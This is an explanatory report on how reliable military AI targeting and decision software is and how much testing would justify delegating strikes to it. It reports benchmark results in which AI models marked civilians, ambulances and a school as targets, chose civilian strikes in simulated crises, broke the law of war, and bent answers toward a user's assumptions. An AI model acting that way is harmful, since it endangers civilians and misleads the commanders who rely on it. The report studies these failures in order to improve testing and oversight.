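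### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported, at its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the alert to his superiors. According to Defense One, he withheld it because he distrusted the new system and was sure that a real attack would involve more than five missiles.

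Petrov treated the report of five missiles as evidence of a false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that one real first strike in 1,000 would start with five missiles, but one false alarm in ten would show that many. Seeing five missiles would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by 100. Petrov could reason this way because he had an idea of what an attacker would be trying to achieve.

Petrov's case shows that a person can stop a false alarm from going further, but one case cannot show how often people would do so. The crew of the Vincennes also had a chance to doubt a threat, and they shot down an airliner. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, because his superiors might have doubted the alert too. Payne observes that historians can examine only nuclear crises that ended without nuclear use, which may make human restraint look more reliable than it is.

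It is uncertain whether software would have done as well as Petrov. Scharre notes that nobody has training data on a surprise nuclear attack, or a good way to test a program that is supposed to predict one. The Soviet Union tried to predict one in the 1980s with a system called VRYAN, which looked for signs such as stockpiles in American blood banks. Intelligence officers, whose bosses judged them on how much they reported, filled it with bogus data. CSIS argues that a program trained on history would tend to rate war as unlikely because wars are rare. Such a program might have matched Petrov's judgment, but it might also miss a real attack.

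### Slowing an exchange down

A government can limit its own automatic retaliation without anyone's agreement. It could let machines shoot down incoming missiles on their own but require a person's approval to attack the launchers or to strike a network not yet involved. It could also keep any automatic counter-attack smaller than the attack. If both sides kept each counter-attack to 0.9 times the size of the attack before it, strikes would shrink by 19% with each round of one strike per side. However, an enemy who learns of these limits can plan around them. The limit on size also assumes that the software can measure how large an attack is, which is hard on a computer network.

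Hotlines help only when the automated systems respond to each other slowly enough for leaders to make a telephone call. In the CSIS game, both groups wanted direct contact with the rival's leaders, and the group that was unsure about the rival's AI sought more contact. Some players worried that the rival's automated warning system would mistake extra reconnaissance flights for preparations to attack. A call beforehand could reduce that risk. Governments could also tell each other when they switch defences to automatic, but RAND's players used those settings to show resolve, so a rival might take the message as a threat.

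The American think tank CNAS (2021) warns that combat too fast for people to follow could make wars harder to control and harder to end. A leader who agrees to a ceasefire must be able to reach and stop every automated unit, including drones that have lost their radio links.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty requiring every side's AI systems to suspend or scale back offensive action if a conflict escalates too fast. The treaty would measure escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. Surveillance would continue during a pause so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center concedes that this could favour an aggressor who achieves its aims without triggering a pause. The proposal would let defenders respond in proportion, and the Center accepts that they might lose some ground in exchange for avoiding a wider war.

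Pausing would be hard for a country under attack. An attacker who expected a pause would also have a reason to strike before it began, as traders rush to sell before a trading halt. Each government would have to trust that its enemy's software contained the circuit breaker. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but does not know how anyone would put it into practice.

There is more agreement on nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. These commitments cover only the final decision, so governments can still automate the warnings and advice that come before it. The leaders in Price and colleagues' story approved the nuclear strikes themselves, so they would have kept such a promise.

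## How AI recognition and language models fail in war

How far commanders can trust a machine's warnings and advice depends partly on the kind of software that produced them. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another. Fog can prevent a program from labelling vehicles in drone video, but it doesn't affect a language model that summarises intelligence files. The language model may instead add a sentence that no file supports.

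### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose recognition software scans 100,000 objects, 100 of which are missile launchers. It detects 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 objects. That produces 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct.

More generally, let *p* be the share of objects that are targets, *d* the share of targets the software detects, and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, the false-alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does. Detecting every launcher would leave the share of correct alarms at about 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

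A second sensor with the same error rates could check each flagged object. It would confirm about 90 launchers and 10 other objects, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but it would miss five more launchers. This works only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Both may misidentify a crane lorry shaped like a launcher.

Test scores can hide how unreliable detections become when targets are rare, because test images tend to be full of things to find. In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, including co-authors from West Point and the Pentagon, trained a program to find people, vehicles and other objects in simulated drone images of a city. On clear images like those it had trained on, 75% of its detections were right, and it found 62% of the objects. With about 13 objects per image, that means two to three false detections per image. If it made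 as many false detections per image over open country, with one object in every ten images, only about 2% of its detections would be right.

### When conditions change

The same program did far worse when Ngu and colleagues tested it on three sets of images that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. The table shows its results on the hardest set, along with those of a program trained on rainy images.

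| Program and test images | Detections that were right | Objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images, tested on clear images | 75% | 62% |
| Trained on clear images, tested in mixed weather | 16% | 14% |
| The same, with a filter for likely errors | 54% | 13% |
| Trained on rainy images, tested in mixed weather | 46% | 25% |

This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it is used in. The filter removed most of the false alarms by discarding detections that broke simple rules, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle, but it couldn't recover objects the program had missed. Each program was trained on only 1,000 simulated images, so a fielded system should do better. But bad weather also roughly halved Maven's recognition rate.

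Imaging radar works through cloud and at night, but the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes its images as highly sensitive to changes in the sensor, resolution and viewing angle. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) notes that a target's shadow shrinks when the radar views the target from a higher angle. A launcher three metres tall casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long when the radar is 15 degrees above the horizontal, but only three metres long at 45 degrees. A model that had learned to recognise the long shadow might miss the launcher at the steeper angle.

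Developers rarely have enough real radar images of enemy equipment from every angle, so they simulate them. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), models trained on simulated images do not generalise well to real measurements.

People's habits change too. Lavender reportedly gave people higher scores if they changed phones often, so it would flag more civilians if bombing drove families to borrow and swap phones. The army could retrain the software once it noticed the problem, but during a war it may have few confirmed cases to check the scores against.

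### Camouflage, decoys and false signals

An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic tested how well AI models could write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. A marker identified the vehicle in the first camera image, and the software had to track the vehicle from there. According to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), drones running the best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. The rate fell to 47% when the car moved and to 8% when its colour blended into the background. No model consistently succeeded in tests with camouflage, decoys or an evasive driver.

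These figures don't describe the drones now in combat. Each model had only 12 launches to write and improve its program, and none used a trained recognition system. The simulated camera was also worse than some real ones. The results still suggest that a demonstration against a bright, parked vehicle reveals little about performance against an enemy who is hiding.

False signals can be harder to handle than missing ones. In a separate navigation test, the better models' software noticed when the satellite signal vanished and switched to other sensors, although it often fell well short of the required accuracy. All the models did poorly when the signal stayed on but drifted slowly from the true position. A slow drift is less obvious than a missing signal because it can look like ordinary movement.

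Decoys make the rare-target problem worse. If an enemy places nine decoys around each launcher, and the software flags 95% of launchers and half of the decoys, only about 17% of its alarms will be right. Decoys also fool people, and Anthropic gives no human results for its drone tests, so the tests don't establish whether a pilot would have done better.

### What a confidence score means

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that 80% of the labels with a score of 80% are correct.

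Suppose a program labels 100 objects with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. Staff check the labels and find that 70 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. The 60% scores are calibrated, but the 90% scores are 20 points too high. The gap between confidence and accuracy averages 10 points over all 200 labels. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of average to measure calibration.

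Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help a reviewer find errors. A program that gives every label a score of 75% and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong labels have the same score as its right ones. To help the reviewer, the scores must be lower for wrong labels than for right ones, a property called discrimination.

Calibration also depends on how common the targets are. Suppose a developer calibrates a program on a test set in which half the objects are launchers. A score of 90% then means that launchers produce such an image nine times as often as other objects. If other objects outnumber launchers by 999 to one in the field, the odds that an object with that score is a launcher are 9 to 999, or about 1%. If a commander let the program approve every nomination above 90%, nearly all of those approvals would be wrong, even though the program had passed its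 calibration test.

### What an image cannot show

Some errors would remain even if a program recognised every object perfectly. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, reports that AI models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets in mostly computer-generated drone images. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy, so its findings don't give an error rate for a real weapon.

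A better model could avoid some of these mistakes by recognizing visible signs, such as an ambulance's emblem or a surrendering soldier's raised hands. But an image can show only signs of an intention to surrender. A soldier lying still may be wounded, dead or waiting to shoot, and a warehouse may look the same from above after 200 displaced people move in.

A human reviewer who has only the same picture can't settle these questions either. The reviewer needs another source, such as a recent report from the ground, a list of shelters or an intercepted message. Even that source may be out of date, as the record for the school in Minab was.

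### Language models that read files and rank targets

A language model is useful for this work because it can read those reports, but it can also misreport them. Because it writes by predicting which text is likely to come next, it may make up a plausible last known position for a launcher when the file doesn't give one. It may also leave out an important line, such as one about a new school gate.

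Omissions in a model's summary are harder to catch than invented details. If a headquarters required the model to cite a page for every statement, an officer could check the cited page and see that an invented position wasn't on it. To find what the summary left out, the officer would have to read the whole file.

Models also make worse decisions when the information they receive is incomplete. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Some tests removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, and decision quality fell sharply. The models also did worse in complex terrain and when one side was much stronger.

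The leading commercial models in that study mostly respected the law of war, but small models broke it in nearly 70% of cases. Vehicles and drones have limited computing power, so an army may need to use small models on them, and the results for large models don't apply to these. Compressing a model to fit also made its decisions much worse. Having models write out their reasoning first reduced violations, though this takes extra time.

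Older models did badly too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three since-replaced models, all of which chose to attack civilian objects. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The difference suggests that the harm a force risks depends partly on which model it chooses. These results can't be compared with WARBENCH's to measure how far models have improved since, because WARBENCH used different scenarios and scoring.

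### The same question, a different answer

A staff officer who asks a language model to rank ten targets may get a different order the next time. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, all five of a model's answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions, and at least four matched on 67%. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every question would give five matching answers about 44% of the time. So a model can look fairly consistent from one answer to the next and still give differing answers to more than half the questions when each is asked five times.

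Vals AI showed models satellite images of the area around the Minab school, taken in 2024 and 2025 before the strike, and asked them to mark and rank targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials, or 22 times, so an officer who ran it once could have received either answer.

Three OpenAI models never marked the school under the first description of the task, but marked the same school in 28% to 41% of trials when Vals AI described the task differently. A model might leave the school unmarked because it recognised a school or because it declined the task, so the result under the first description is weak evidence that these models read the image better.

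Wording also matters because language models tend to go along with the user's assumptions. An officer who writes "Summarise the evidence that this is a command post" is likely to get a more one-sided answer than one who asks what the building is. Jensen and colleagues tested a related effect by adding two sentences to some crisis questions, one stating that the country's survival was at risk and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons more often. Some of that change could be reasonable, since a threat to survival is relevant to the decision. The researchers added both sentences together, so their results can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the suggestion.

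Wording the question neutrally and asking it several times would expose some of these problems with little effort. But five matching answers can still all be wrong, especially if they are based on the same outdated file.

### Average success and consistency

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on particular tasks or at random. Two agents could each succeed 80% of the time, even if one always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. A headquarters could learn which 20 tasks to keep from the first agent, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail. The second agent would complete a given task five times in a row only about 33% of the time.

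Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *q*, its consistency on that task is (2*q* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

Repeating the work helps only the second agent, because the first would fail the same 20 tasks however often staff ran it. If they ran the second agent five times and took the majority result, that result would be right about 94% of the time, provided the runs were independent and the results were easy to compare.

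The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of civilian tasks, airline customer service and research on the web and in files. The models' average success rose substantially over that period, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Even recent models often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. The researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, but tiny differences in a computer's arithmetic can also change an answer.

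Some parts of reliability have improved more. Recent models' confidence scores match their success rates better, and they break fewer of the rules set for a task. They also handle technical faults well, such as a tool that stops responding, though rewording an instruction still makes some of them perform worse. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

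The study includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not later ones such as GPT-6 Astra. Neither set of tasks is military, and an agent that mishandles a refund won't necessarily plan a strike badly. Still, a force can't assume that agents with higher average scores are consistent.

### Fifty steps in a row

Inconsistency matters more when an agent works through a long task. If one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task correctly about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 95%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

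Like the earlier calculation for 13 planning steps, this one assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. Agents sometimes notice their own errors, however. If they or their supervisors caught and fixed 80% of the mistakes at each step, the chance of a correct result would rise to about 90%.

An early mistake can make later steps go wrong in ways that look right. Suppose an agent mislabels a clinic as a command post. It may then choose a suitable weapon, a safe route and a good time of day for attacking a command post. An officer who checks only the finished plan will find no flaw in those choices. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. It adds that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and that an average score hides this difference.

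### Compared with the people they would replace

People also make these mistakes, and an army that rejects software for being imperfect may keep a staff that does worse. CSET points out that large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent mistaken strikes such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It is fair to compare the software with the people who would otherwise do the job, given the same information and time.

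Where researchers have tested both people and AI, which performed better depended on the task. Analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, but the best planning tool in DASH-3 outperformed people who were working outside their normal training.

AI models are now better than most people at working out where a photograph was taken. In Anthropic's tests on 6,000 photographs, the best model's median error was 37 kilometres. Elite players of an online geography game had a median error of 151 kilometres, though they saw different pictures and could look around the scene. But the model placed only 24% of the photographs within one kilometre, which is far too inaccurate for aiming a weapon.

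Comparing the accuracy of analysts and software only on material that people have examined leaves out the rest of what a force collects. American officers cited by The Decoder say that human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence a force typically collects. If objects of interest were spread evenly through everything collected, analysts who recognised 84% of those they saw would find about 3% of the total. Software that recognised 60% and examined everything would find 60%. In practice analysts choose the most promising material, so the gap would be smaller. The same staff would also have to check the software's false alarms, which would come from 25 times as much material as the analysts examine.

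The Belfer Center considers it plausible that AI could reduce misidentification and harm to civilians. It describes systems that look for passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack when they detect a risk. Such a system could help even if it made many mistakes, because a false alarm would usually cause only a delay, although in air defence that delay could lead to the loss of a ship.

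Evidence from actual operations is limited. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of military AI in American operations in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose. This finding counts against claims that the software has already made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for them may also have changed.

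Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI to the US government, has said that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. His judgement concerns general-purpose models and does not necessarily apply to a ship's defensive gun, which does one narrow job.

Even when people and software have the same average error rate, their errors can be distributed very differently. If 100 crews each have an independent 5% chance of misidentifying a new type of ambulance, about five of them will probably get it wrong. If 100 drones run the same model, and there is a 5% chance that it has learned the wrong label for that ambulance, probably none of them will get it wrong, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 will.

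## How much testing would justify delegation

Because all 100 drones run the same model, a force can test one of them before a war and learn how the rest would label the new ambulance, which it can't do with 100 crews. Before letting the drones attack without approval, the force would need more than a few correct labels. It would have to show that the software's error rate is below a stated limit, under stated conditions, and no worse than that of the people it would replace. It should fix the limit and the conditions before testing starts, because it is easy to choose a limit afterward that suits the results.

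The acceptable error rate depends on how many decisions the software will make and how much harm a mistake would do. At 1,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 1% means ten mistakes a day, which a force might accept in sorting spare parts but not in choosing buildings to bomb. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, but gives no number.

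It can take fewer trials to show that software outperforms people than to show that it is almost never wrong. If a staff wrongly approves 5% of nominations and the software 2%, a test with about 460 cases for each would have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the software is better. But 2% may still be above the limit for wrong approvals.

### The number of clean trials

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is only 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true failure rate is below *p*. For a confidence level *C*, testers set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solve for *n*:

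*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, *n*, the number of trials needed without a failure, is roughly three divided by the failure rate. For friendly aircraft to be only 1% of its targets over Iraq in 2003, Patriot could have targeted one by mistake only once in about 450,000 friendly sorties. Demonstrating that beforehand would have taken about 1.35 million friendly flights without a mistake, 33 times as many as the coalition flew in that war.

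A system also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails 0.5% of the time meets a 1% limit, but it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Even one that fails 0.1% of the time would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

### Why the number grows

Testers need 299 trials without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate, 473 if they allow one failure, and 628 if they allow two. They have to choose the allowance in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until a system passes will eventually approve some that are too unreliable.

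Testing each combination of conditions separately requires many more trials. Two light levels, three kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, and jamming either on or off make 48 combinations. At 299 trials each, the system would have to complete 14,352 trials without a failure. Spreading 299 trials across all 48 combinations would leave about six for each. A system that failed 30% of the time in one combination and never in the others would average a failure rate of only 0.6% across them, and would pass that test about one time in eight.

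Real conditions vary far more than this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. Testers can reduce the number of runs by choosing combinations carefully. Ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings for any two factors. Those six runs can expose a fault that appears whenever, say, fog and jamming coincide, but they can't establish a failure rate of 0.1%.

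The formula also assumes trials are independent. If a drone flies past the same 30 trucks ten times each, its 300 passes provide much less evidence than single passes over 300 different trucks, because software that fails on a truck once will probably fail on it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between passes over the same truck, the 300 passes are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

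Trial results may no longer apply after a software update, because the trials tested the old version. Repeating 2,995 trials after each monthly update would take 35,940 trials a year. Testers can save effort by rerunning stored cases and repeating live trials only for the functions a change could affect. That is reasonable for ordinary code with well-separated parts, but retraining a neural network can change its answer to any image. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo calls for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of release, which leaves little time for either kind of retesting.

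A more basic problem is that opponents adapt. In the example with 48 combinations, the average failure rate of 0.6% holds only if all of them are equally common. If the bad combination is smoke at dusk, an enemy who discovers this will attack at dusk and bring smoke, and the failure rate will rise to 30%. The force therefore needs testers who play the enemy, know how the system works and have time to look for its weak points. They can report which tricks worked and how much effort each took, but no formula can turn those findings into a failure rate.

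### Simulation and silent running

Nobody can fly a billion test missions, but a computer can simulate them faster than real time. Simulation is very good at finding failures because software can search for the combinations of fog, angle and speed at which the system starts to fail. Testers can then focus their live trials on those combinations.

Success in simulation is weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a system completes 29,956 simulated missions without a failure, but 1% of real missions involve something the simulator leaves out, such as glare off wet roads, and the system fails in half of those. Its real failure rate is at least 0.5%, or 50 times the 0.01% rate the simulation seemed to rule out. Further runs of the same simulator would not reveal the problem. Testers can check a simulator by having it predict the results of live trials before they take place.

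The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent testing office. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says simulators are hard to keep current because rival powers develop weapons faster than the United States builds validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

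In silent running, the software receives real data and records what it would have done, while people make the actual decisions. A headquarters that clears 80 nominations an hour would produce 2,995 trials in about 37 hours, and the testing would put no one at risk. Collecting that many trials would take far longer in missile defence, since Patriot batteries encountered only nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 campaign.

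Someone still has to establish the right answer for each case. If testers count the staff's decision as correct, software that copies the staff's mistakes will get a perfect score. If they investigate only the cases where the software and the staff disagreed, they will miss the errors both made, such as approving a school as a target because of an old record. They need to check a random sample of the agreed cases too, using newer evidence. Silent running also can't reveal how an enemy would respond to the software, because the enemy sees only the results of the staff's decisions.

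### Referring doubtful cases

Software can refer the cases with the lowest confidence scores to a person, which can lower its error rate but does not prevent errors with high confidence scores. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them are among the 200 cases with the lowest scores. If it refers those 200, it makes ten errors in the 800 it still decides, which cuts its error rate from 5% to 1.25%.

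The staff must also be able to handle the referrals. If software receives 120 nominations an hour and refers 20% of them, reviewers get 24. If smoke over a city raises the share to 70%, they get 84, slightly more than the four reviewers in the earlier example could clear. An enemy could cause such a surge deliberately. Testers should measure how often the software refers cases in bad conditions, and commanders have to decide what happens when no one reviews a case in time. Holding a nomination is usually safe if the target is a building, but not if it is an incoming missile.

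### A simple monitor that can take over

Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic system that keeps them from flying into the ground. It continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so it rarely interferes with normal flying. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the jet out of a supersonic dive. It has saved more than ten pilots.

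A monitor like this can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an autopilot flies towards the ground in fewer than one flight in 100, and the monitor fails to correct fewer than one in 1,000 of those dives. Together they would crash in fewer than one flight in 100,000. Testing them as a single unit would take about 300,000 flights without a crash. Testing them separately would take 299 flights without a dive for the autopilot and 2,995 corrected dives for the monitor, though at slightly lower overall confidence. The saving disappears if one fault, such as a wrong position reading, defeats both parts.

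DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, relied on a similar arrangement when AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, with safety pilots aboard who could take control. They could not have repeated thousands of trials after each change. The flights showed that a team can develop such software safely, but showing that it is ready for combat without the pilots would take more evidence.

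A monitor is unusually well suited to preventing crashes, because the system can measure the danger and there is one clear way to avoid it. It has no comparable way to measure whether a man with a shovel is a fighter. But a monitor can enforce limits that people have written down. It can block any attack outside a set area, after a set time, beyond a set number of shots or based on an old image. With a current map of schools, it could have blocked the nomination at Minab, much as a hard block stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order.

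### Safety arguments and wider authority in stages

The Department of Defense's guidebook concludes that no single test method can provide enough evidence about an autonomous system. It recommends combining results from different methods in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence.

For a drone interceptor, the main claim might be that it will attack fewer than one in 1,000 friendly aircraft that enter its zone. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the radar detects every aircraft in the zone and that the software can tell a light aircraft from an attack drone. Each claim needs evidence and a list of assumptions. A reviewer can then see, for example, that the evidence for the software claim comes from trials in clear weather, which a single overall score would hide.

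A safety case fails when people write it to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, given its long record of flying. A force could guard against this by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case and letting that team delay approval.

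A force can also extend the software's authority in stages. It might first run the software silently, then let it make recommendations, then let it act unless a person objects within a set time, and finally let it act alone in one small area. Early failures then do less harm. But success at one stage is not direct evidence that the software will succeed at the next. People who approve each action catch some of the errors, so a good record may be partly due to them. Commanders are also more likely to extend authority than to withdraw it, much as Citigroup's staff raised a safety limit in a crisis and left it there for two years. The plan should therefore specify in advance which events will send the software back a stage.

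### Testing the crew and the software together

If a person will review the software's proposals, the force needs to know the error rate of the person and software combined. Testers can give the same cases to the staff alone, the software alone and both together. Suppose the error rates are 5%, 2% and 3%. The staff make fewer errors with the software than without it, but the software makes fewer still on its own, perhaps because the staff reject some of its correct proposals. The force could then change the review procedure, or let the software decide alone if 2% is within the limit.

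Tests of human oversight should run at wartime pace, because a slower trial would overstate how many errors rushed reviewers catch. Shifts should be as long as real ones, with the same interruptions and broken radio links.

Good software makes too few mistakes for testers to measure how well reviewers catch them, so testers have to plant errors. By the formula above, reviewers who catch all 29 of 29 planted errors probably miss fewer than 10% of errors of that kind.

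*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, requires testers to assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. This is harder to measure, and the guidebook describes the Pentagon's measures for teams of people and machines as neither comprehensive nor mature. DOT&E reports that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys can show that a crew felt overloaded, but they can't measure how many errors the crew missed.

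### Research programmes and gaps in the guidance

DARPA began several relevant programmes in 2024 and 2025. AIQ seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. The formula above doesn't take into account how a system works, so such guarantees could reduce the number of trials needed, though they would hold only under the conditions they assume. SABER is building teams to attack AI in battlefield systems, for example with false data or electronic interference. ASIMOV is developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is, so that testers don't judge a system only on easy cases.

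The official guidance covers older kinds of AI best, and the manual's rules for them are sound. Independent testers must keep some test data secret from the developers and include unfamiliar cases. They must also support monitoring after the system enters service, including a way to return to an earlier version if the system performs badly. But the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action. A language model that ranks targets for a commander is therefore covered by neither document, although it could affect thousands of strikes.

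A newer instruction fills part of this gap. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that since September 2026 military organisations have had to check each AI tool's performance against benchmarks before deployment and keep checking it in use. A person must approve any AI-written change to safety-critical code. But each organisation assesses the risks of its own uses and decides how to address them, which leaves a lot of discretion to one that wants to move quickly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging.

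### A smaller testing office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it works in combat. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. It went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work that the law did not require and save $300 million a year. Robert Behler, who led the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do what he called "an enormous job", CBS News reported.

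Some of the posts have since been restored. Tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, add up to 45 posts in January 2026. But staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know. One of these fields was electronic warfare, which matters for AI because jamming can mislead a system's sensors. Staff also lost access to central test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

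DOT&E oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 the year before, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. A letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) notes that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid some tests.

It is too early to measure the damage. DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests adequate in the 2025 fiscal year, a share similar to the previous nine years', but the year ended only four months after the cuts. Outsiders will also find it harder to follow later effects. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office has taken all its public reports off its website. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own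 oversight* (2026) reports that the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation affected testing.

The office that oversees responsible use of AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. DOT&E says that quantifying the performance and risk of AI systems will require more expertise in software integration and data analysis.

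### Fielding early and learning in use

People can die while a military waits for better evidence. Suppose a staff makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 5% wrong, while software would get 2% wrong. Each month of testing then leads to 30 extra mistakes. The enemy may also change its drones before a two-year test ends. A system used in a war collects data from it every day, and no test range can reproduce those conditions. DOT&E now wants to use data from early versions of systems in the field.

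However, early use produces evidence only if someone collects it. DOT&E published 28 evaluations in the 2025 fiscal year, and in ten it could not fully judge the system because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data. The problem is worse in targeting, because a force may never learn that the person it killed was a civilian. Even when it learns of a mistake, it may restrict access to the evidence, as Central Command did after the Minab strike.

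Testing also reveals faults that sponsors miss or play down. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness DOT&E could judge that year, only four were fully effective. These were military systems of many kinds, and 11 is too few to establish a trend. But without the tests, forces would have discovered the other seven systems' problems in use.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a rapid update of the directive on autonomous weapons to remove what it called unnecessary barriers to deployment. A letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warns that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally restricts American use of its bases. Any lesson from that first failure would come too late to prevent the deaths or the restrictions.

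The Pentagon could avoid some delay without weakening its tests. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated small steps and using digital copies of systems. The Pentagon fully accepted seven and partly accepted five, but had acted on none by August 2026, according to the letter to Hegseth.

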